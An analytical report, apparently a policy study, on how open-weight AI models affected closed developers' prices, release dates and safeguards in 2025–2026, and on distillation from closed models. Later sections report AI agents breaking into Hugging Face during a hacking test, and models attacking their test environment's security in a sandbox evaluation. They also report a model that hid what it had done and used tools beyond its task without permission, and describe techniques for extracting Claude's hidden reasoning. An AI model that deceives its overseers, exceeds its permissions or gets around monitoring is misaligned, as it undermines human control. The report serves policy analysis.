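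A closed developer has no rival selling its own model, but it does compete with the hosts of open ones. Suppose a firm values a job at \$30 if the closed model does it and \$24 if the best open model does. Computing costs \$2 either way, and hosts sell the open model's work for \$2.20. The firm comes out \$21.80 ahead by using the open model, so it will pay the closed developer at most \$8.20. In general,

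$$p_{\text{closed}} \le p_{\text{open}} + (v_{\text{closed}} - v_{\text{open}})$$

where $p$ is the price of each model and $v$ is what its work is worth to the customer. The closed developer can charge extra only for what the open model lacks. Before the open release, and with no other rival, it could have charged almost \$30.

In the same example, if the developer withholds its lead and sells a model no better than the open one, it can charge only \$2.20, and its profit per job falls from \$6.20 to 20 cents. If it turns away a job that the open model does equally well, it loses only 20 cents. The floor argument is therefore right that guarding a capability below the floor loses sales, but those sales earn little. The larger risk is that a customer annoyed by refusals will take its profitable work elsewhere too.

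Customers also pay for things that don't come with the weights. Taboga lists software built around the model, reliable service, and a supplier that accepts legal liability. Switching models takes work too. A closed developer can therefore charge somewhat more than an equally capable open model costs, and it would keep that extra revenue even if it withheld any model more capable than the best open one.

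### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it from an existing model, V3, by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and also allowed people to train other models on R1's output (DeepSeek, 2025).

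DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, then the leading closed reasoning model. It reported that R1 scored slightly higher on competition mathematics (79.8% to 79.2%) and on repairing real software faults (49.2% to 48.9%), but lower on graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found o1 ahead on six of the eleven results available for both models. It judged the two roughly equal, with o1 probably a little better, since developers tend to publish scores that favor their own models.

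Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI charged \$15 per million input tokens and \$60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times DeepSeek's prices of \$0.55 and \$2.19.

Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, although it could not rule out that R1 was also cheaper to run. It thought DeepSeek was selling at close to cost, and other hosts' prices support that. The median price among companies serving R1 was \$1.35 for input and \$4.00 for output in April 2026, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)* (2026). Competition had not pushed the typical host below DeepSeek's original price, which suggests that DeepSeek had left little profit to compete away. The hosts' median output price was still a fifteenth of what OpenAI had charged for o1.

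### The price cuts of 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1. *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM* (Willison, 2025) lists its price as \$1.10 for input and \$4.40 for output, 93% less than o1 and twice as much as R1. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at its medium setting. o3-mini was also the first reasoning model that OpenAI let people use in ChatGPT for free.

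The Decoder, a technology news site, thought the price was probably a response to R1. The release itself was not, because OpenAI had already shown o3-mini in December 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* reported then that a cost-effective version would follow in late January. OpenAI could still have lowered the price after seeing R1's, but there is no public record of what it had planned to charge.

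Other prices did not move. OpenAI still listed o1 at \$15 and \$60 on the day o3-mini came out. GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, cost \$2.50 and \$10 that January and the same in June. Anthropic charged \$3 and \$15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when R1 appeared, and the same for its successor, Sonnet 4. Customers got a better model for the same money, but Anthropic had not tried to match DeepSeek's prices.

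The largest cut came on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI reduced o3's prices from \$10 and \$40 to \$2 and \$8. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI o3 model price reduced by 80%*, OpenAI said that it had made its servers more efficient and called the product the "same exact model—just cheaper". The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* instead connected the cut to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that performed about as well as o3 and had been much cheaper. The timing also fits competition from an open model, since DeepSeek had published an improved R1 in May, but Gemini was the closer substitute.

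Efficiency and competition can both help explain falling prices. Lower costs let a company cut its price without losing money, and competition gives it a reason to do so instead of keeping the savings.

### Prices were already falling

R1 caused the cuts only if prices fell further or sooner than they would have without it, and they had already been falling fast for years. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year, and prices for other scores fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year.

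The reasoning models barely fit within that range. OpenAI first charged \$15 and \$60 for this kind of model in September 2024, with o1-preview. When o3-mini was released 141 days later, comparable reasoning cost nearly fourteen times less. At that rate, prices would fall by a factor of about 870 in a year. Such an unusually fast decline is mild evidence that something besides the normal trend contributed. But new products often start with high margins, so a steep first cut would not be surprising even without R1.

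Price competition also began before R1. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the trend in prices changed most sharply in May 2024. That month OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at \$5 for input, compared with \$30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at \$0.14. The test used only 60 prices that Du gathered by hand, so the exact month is uncertain. The earlier start weakens the claim that R1 began the price war, but open models could still have helped cause it, because V2 was also open-weight.

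*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong analysis, gives some support to that broader claim. It found that prices for models with open licences fell less than prices across the whole market. Hosts of open models already sell near cost, so their prices mostly follow the cost of computing. The larger fall across the whole market therefore probably means that closed developers accepted thinner margins as well as saving on computing. The analysis suggests that cheap open models brought down the prices of later closed ones, but a price war between closed developers could have produced the same pattern.

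In Du's data, the typical price of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.6 years, but flagship prices had no clear trend. OpenAI, for example, charged \$60 for o1's output, \$40 and then \$8 for o3's, and \$30 for that of its 2026 flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Open and closed prices in 2026

By July 2026 customers could choose among several open models that came close to the closed frontier. Taboga compares their list prices, per million tokens, with the cost of putting each model through the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

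| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | \$10.00 | \$50.00 | \$5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | \$5.00 | \$25.00 | \$3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | \$5.00 | \$30.00 | \$3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | \$3.00 | \$15.00 | \$2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | \$1.40 | \$4.40 | \$712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | \$2.00 | \$6.00 | \$640 |

The last column better reflects what customers pay, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Its tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but running the index on Kimi K3 cost 43% as much as running it on Fable 5.

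Kimi K3 was the strongest of the six open models and by far the most expensive. Moonshot AI announced these prices on 16 July, before it had published the weights, so no other host could undercut it. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it hard for a small host to run. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the hardware to serve them, and when computing capacity is scarce, even an open model can sell for well above cost.

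DeepSeek's V4 models were at the other end of the market. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated that V4 Flash cost roughly 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the median leading open model cost only about 15% less. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the typical discount much higher, with open models about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. The estimates differ partly because Tunguz used GPT-5.2, which was seven months old by then and cheap for a closed flagship, whereas Demirer and colleagues compared models of similar quality across the market.

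Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first such increase by an open developer. DeepSeek's customers can keep using the same model through another host if one can run it for less, whereas a closed developer's customers would have to accept the increase or change models.

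Closed models can also push down prices. Grok 4.5 is closed, yet running the index on it cost less than on GLM-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced pressure at the cheaper end of the market even if Z.ai had never published its weights.

### Where the work and the money went

Cloutier and colleagues object to treating R1 as the start of serious competition from open models. They write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

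Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace developers use to send requests to many different models, largely support them. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter when R1 came out and 62% a year later. By the week of 20 July 2026, their share had dropped to 23%. "No one" is an exaggeration, but any effect R1 had on prices did not come from taking a large share of the work away from closed models. R1 might still have made closed developers worry that a successor would do so.

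Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, and that DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer receiving the most requests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, but the ranking comes from OpenRouter's own data. The bigger problem is that OpenRouter makes switching easy and so attracts customers who care about price, which means its usage shares probably overstate how far large companies with direct contracts have moved to open models.

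Shares of tokens are also a poor guide to shares of spending. In mid-2025, according to a study that Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of \$1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter and open ones \$0.23. If those averages still held in July 2026 and all other models were priced like open ones, the four American companies would have collected about 70% of the money with 23% of the tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, found that customers used closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for low-value work in bulk.

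Weekly use of closed developers' models on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than \$65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. Some customers did leave. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Anthropic might have grown even faster without open competitors, but open models had clearly not made it unprofitable to sell a better model.

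### What caused the cuts

The best evidence that open models lower closed prices comes from 30 July 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of two of the three versions of GPT-5.6 it had announced a month earlier. It cut Luna, the cheapest, by 80%, from \$1 and \$6 to \$0.20 and \$1.20, and the mid-range Terra by 20%, to \$2 and \$12. It left Sol, the flagship, at \$5 and \$30. Willison (2026) recorded the launch prices.

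These are the cuts one would expect if open models were holding down the prices of similarly capable closed models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares Luna to the best models of a year before. Open models trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, so customers could already download something about as good as Luna. The match is rough, since OpenAI also reports that Luna beat Fable 5 on one test of professional work. Sol was still ahead of every open model, so OpenAI had no need to discount it.

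OpenAI again credited efficiency, reporting that one set of software improvements had cut the cost of serving its model by 20% and that another had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together those would save about 30%, well short of Luna's 80% discount. Other improvements, for which OpenAI gave no figures, may account for the rest. Efficiency alone still doesn't explain why Luna's customers got a discount while Sol's got only an option to pay double for faster answers.

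It would also be odd for OpenAI to cut prices this far just to attract more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, estimated that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Revenue then stays about level while the developer pays to serve more requests. *State of AI* found an even weaker response, of less than 1%, but it compared different models, and the more expensive ones are usually better. On either estimate, a company without serious competitors would gain little from a large cut unless its costs had fallen a lot or it was trying to build long-term demand.

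Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Open models were therefore probably a cause of the July cuts, alongside cheaper computing and closed rivals such as Grok. The case that R1 caused the 2025 cuts is much weaker, because OpenAI had planned o3-mini before R1 appeared and o3's nearest competitor was Gemini.

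Share prices suggest that investors expected Kimi K3, an open model, to take business mainly from companies selling similar models. In the days around its announcement, shares in Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, fell 35% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, fell 17%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Taboga does not attribute the falls to K3 alone, because chip shares were already dropping and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated in the same week.

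For a closed developer considering restraint, the gap between its own models' prices matters more than the general decline in prices. In June 2026, Sol's output cost five times as much per token as Luna's, and after the July cuts it cost 25 times as much. OpenAI would now give up far more revenue by withholding what only Sol can do than by refusing work that Luna or a downloaded model could also do.

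## What open releases did to rivals' release dates and safeguards

Competition from open models may lead closed developers to release models sooner or guard them less, as well as to charge less. Speed and protection can change separately. A company can launch a finished model two weeks early with every safeguard in place, or it can keep to its schedule and cut the testing. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which took or reportedly took these steps in the months after DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025:

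| Date | OpenAI's step | Did OpenAI name an open-weight rival? | Had OpenAI planned it before R1? | Do closed rivals explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Promised to bring some releases forward | Yes, R1 | No known plan | Less well |
| 31 January 2025 | Released o3-mini | No | Yes | Yes |
| 31 January 2025 | Let people use o3-mini for free | No | Unknown | Partly |
| 6 February 2025 | Showed more of o3-mini's reasoning | Yes, R1 | No known plan | Less well |
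| April 2025 (reported) | Gave safety testers days instead of months | No | Unclear when the cuts began | Yes |
| August 2025 | Published the gpt-oss weights | Not directly | No known plan | Poorly |

### Release dates in early 2025

On 27 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "an impressive model" on X and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", The Hill reported. No other closed developer has said so plainly that an open release would change its schedule, but Altman did not say which releases would move or by how much.

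OpenAI already had products close to launch. On the day R1 came out, Altman told followers to lower their expectations but promised "some very cool stuff", according to Futurism. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that his later promise referred to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had shown but not released. OpenAI did not release the full o3 until April, and its original target date is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether R1 brought the launch forward.

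OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini four days after Altman's promise, but it had already scheduled the release for late January, so R1 could have moved the date by a few days at most.

The decision to offer o3-mini for free is more likely to have been a response to R1. Altman announced it on 23 January, when people could already use R1 for free in DeepSeek's own app. But if o3-mini was much cheaper to run than o1, as its low price suggests, OpenAI could have afforded a free version for that reason alone. Either way, free access made the model available to more people without removing any of its safeguards.

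Other companies also launched models within weeks of R1's release. Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available on 5 February, xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. These dates are weak evidence that R1 hurried the launches. Google had promised its model for January and Elon Musk had promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, so both were late. Anthropic had not announced a date that R1 could have changed. None of these companies could have built such a model from scratch in the month after R1.

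### Showing the reasoning and publishing weights

R1 lets users read its full reasoning. OpenAI had shown only short summaries of o1's reasoning, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, and credited R1 for the change. OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning on 6 February but still withheld the raw text.

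The evidence of a response to R1 is strongest for this step in the table, because OpenAI mentioned R1 by name and changed its product within days. But the change was in openness, and it did not make o3-mini any easier to misuse.

In the same session, Altman answered a question about publishing weights and research, and AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked his answer to the "DeepSeek shock". He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

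OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later. Competition from open models explains that decision much better than competition from closed models, since a company does not need to give away weights to compete with Gemini or Claude. R1 may not have been the only cause, because Meta and Alibaba had been publishing strong open models for some time.

OpenAI first aimed to release gpt-oss in early summer. *OpenAI’s open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Altman postponed the release on 10 June because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". A month later he postponed it again for more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explains that OpenAI wanted to review high-risk areas before releasing weights it could not take back.

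Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2 on the day of that second delay. Samaa TV noted that it reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several advanced coding tests. OpenAI therefore took more time for safety just as an open competitor was drawing attention. A less flattering explanation is also possible: OpenAI may have held its model back because a rival had just outshone it. Aidan Clark, who led the work on gpt-oss, said the team wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", which could include performance. If so, competition from Kimi K2 still made the release later.

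### The report of shortened testing

The main evidence that OpenAI weakened its protections in 2025 is a Financial Times report of 11 April. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week, which one person then testing a model called "reckless".

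Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the newspaper's eight sources as saying that tests had become less thorough as well as shorter, and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into reducing risks. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but less thorough testing matters even if every filter stays on, because a company relies on testing to find out which safeguards a model needs.

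It is much harder to blame open models for the cut. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes it to competition, "particularly" from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The article is a short summary of someone else's reporting, so its emphasis on DeepSeek deserves little weight. City AM instead names Google, Meta and xAI, of which only Meta was then mainly a developer of open models. The dates don't establish the cause either, because the comparison is between 2023 and April 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 came out almost two years into that period, less than three months before its end.

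When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had just updated. The spokesperson did not blame a rival or say how much time testers were getting.

Critics saw the update itself as a sign of weakening. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. They also report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, attributed its decisions to "competitive pressure". He may be right, but none of these complaints is specifically about open models. The clause on lowering safeguards to match a less careful rival applies equally to rivals with open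 and closed models.

### The delays of August and September 2026

Open models were much stronger competitors by the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than both its rivals and open developers. If strong open models force closed developers to hurry their releases, OpenAI should have been hurrying then.

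OpenAI instead slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, during a hacking test. In response, it spent two weeks securing its research systems, and during that time it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

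On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The announcement mentioned no competitor, open or closed.

Altman still intended to release Astra generally but wrote that "we need a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos that June, and one of its product heads told Axios that the company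 was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Select customers got it first. OpenAI had never published a release date, so the delay could have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

OpenAI used the time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get past refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Because these are OpenAI's own tests, they are better evidence of what the company worked on than of how well Astra would resist a determined attacker.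 OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would at first obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted. Under the floor argument, a company should hesitate to accept that kind of drawback.

Less than four weeks later OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of what had gone wrong: the model did not follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission.

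GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have sold well. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on work without human help. But Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. That persistence made the model useful, but it may also have led the model to exceed its instructions. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

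### Why a high floor did not prevent the delays

OpenAI had two worries about Astra, and the best open model gave it little reason to dismiss either.

One risk was that criminals would use Astra to attack well-defended systems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4%. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it also tested the model on 20 more recent browser flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When human experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with the access it gives vetted defenders, which is broader than ordinary users would get, but no downloadable model offered criminals anything similar.

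The delay is therefore consistent with the floor argument, which covers only capabilities already available in open-weight models. But the delay is not evidence of what OpenAI would do with a hacking capability that people could already download.

The other worry was that Astra itself would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Similar worries led to GPT-6.1 Astra being shelved. A rival's downloadable model does not reduce this kind of harm.

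Such harm can also occur before a model is on sale, as it did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

The delays were also short compared with OpenAI's lead over open models. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months in general capability, so 27 days took up about 11 to 22 percent of that lead. OpenAI could hold Astra back for a month and still offer a model that no open model could match. The more immediate competitor was Anthropic, which had Claude Fable 5.1 on the market by 1 September. A six-month delay would have been a much harder test, because an open model might have caught up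 before Astra came out.

OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity action plan that frontier hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. A temporary lead can be a reason to hurry, since defenders need time to prepare. Within days of delaying Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6.

Other pressures made restraint easier. An agent that lies about its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont notes that much of the industry was pushing for slower development, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company loses less by waiting if its closest rivals may wait too, and it has more to lose from an accident when politicians are watching. These pressures make it harder to predict what OpenAI would do without them, although they do not make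 the delays insincere.

OpenAI later said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company went ahead with the delay despite competitive pressure.

### How much pressure the record supports

The evidence suggests that open releases had a modest effect on rivals' release dates. OpenAI said it would speed up releases because of R1, and it probably offered o3-mini more widely than it would have without R1. But the evidence doesn't show that R1 brought any launch forward by more than a few days, and OpenAI later delayed one leading model and shelved another, at a time when open competition was stronger. R1 had a larger effect on openness. OpenAI credited it for the decision to show more of its models' reasoning, and had no known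 plan to publish weights before R1.

The evidence that open models weakened safeguards is poor. The April 2025 report gives good reason to think that competition in general reduced testing, but it cannot separate DeepSeek's influence from Google's. In August 2026, security professionals were complaining that models refused too many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work in one set of tests. However, many of those requests were for help building attacks, an area where Sol was still ahead of every open model.

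A better test would use a closed model no more capable than a downloadable one. If its developer relaxed refusals soon after the open release, but kept them for tasks the open model could not do, the open release would be the most likely cause. No such case is on record, but a company could make the change without announcing it, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think it has never happened.

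## How closed releases and open developers' choices move the floor

Closed developers help determine how good the best open-weight model is, because the people who build open models learn from closed ones. Open developers also move this floor when they decide what to train and whether to publish it. The floor argument, which is about how a closed developer should respond to the best open-weight model, nevertheless takes that model as given.

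### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer that wants to distil a rival's closed model proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It gets access to the teacher, openly or through accounts that hide who is asking.
2. It collects prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming.
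3. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
4. It throws out bad answers and tidies the rest.
5. It fine-tunes the student until the student tends to produce similar answers.

In the last step, the student reads a prompt $x$ and learns to predict the teacher's answer $y$ one token at a time. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

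where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token. In the strict sense of the term, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which anyone can compute from an open model. Someone copying a closed model usually has only its text.

A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way.

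The reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so closed developers try to hide it. Claude's API returned a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the successful ones at scale.

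### What closed developers have reported

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. OpenAI had been raising the issue since early 2025. Google described similar attempts on Gemini.

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, and says that developers there used networks of fake accounts, some opened with stolen payment cards. It counted these exchanges (a request and its answer):

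| Developer | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

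The counts are a poor guide to who gained most, since they cover different periods and different uses. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals can also change a lot. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges with Alibaba between April and June. Anthropic's count for May to July was five times as large.

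In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, but do not estimate how much capability any of them gained. They also list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates.

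Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers.

In the sharpest dispute, a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of drawing on Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xia, who replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3 and joked that building a frontier model so fast would be a world record. But Fable 5 had been public since about 9 June, five weeks before K3. That is too short to build a large model from scratch, but it could be long enough to add a late round of fine-tuning.

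The public evidence was thin at the time. Researchers pointed to the lack of it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

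Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and Anthropic also uses distillation to argue for export controls on chips. Their accounts are still good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, because they describe specific techniques and several companies report the same pattern. They are much weaker evidence of how far distillation raised the floor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

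### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines how developers with little computing power stay close to those with far more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A smaller developer could make up for this by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on stronger models' outputs. To narrow the gap, a method must help the smaller developer more than the larger one.

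Epoch doubts that open developers keep up with closed ones through invention. DeepSeek has produced notable methods, but testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can buy the most of it and pay the most for researchers.

Distillation is more promising because it benefits the student model far more than the teacher. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter version came close to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 94.3% to R1's 97.3%, but was further behind on graduate-level science, with 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% in science.

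The training used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude if its exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each. MiniMax therefore probably had enough data for distillation to be useful.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing needed for a given broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, so an open developer might catch up in hacking or biology, and raise the floor there, while staying behind overall. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that strong reasoning still seems to require training by trial and error.

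### Learning without the outputs

A closed release can raise the floor even if nobody trains on its answers. When one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Several developers likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI showed users only summaries of its reasoning.

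Published methods help open developers too, but closed developers also read DeepSeek's papers and can examine its weights, so Epoch doubts that copying makes up for much of the difference in computing power. Copying also takes time. If a developer knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on the day it came out, but its training run took three months, the leader would have those three months to improve.

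Closed models can also help developers build open ones. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure, build reinforcement learning environments and research model designs. Z.ai used it to write training tasks and judge answers, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This help comes from having a capable assistant and doesn't require training the open model on Claude's answers, so blocking the extraction of reasoning would not prevent it.

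### Whether closed restraint slows the floor

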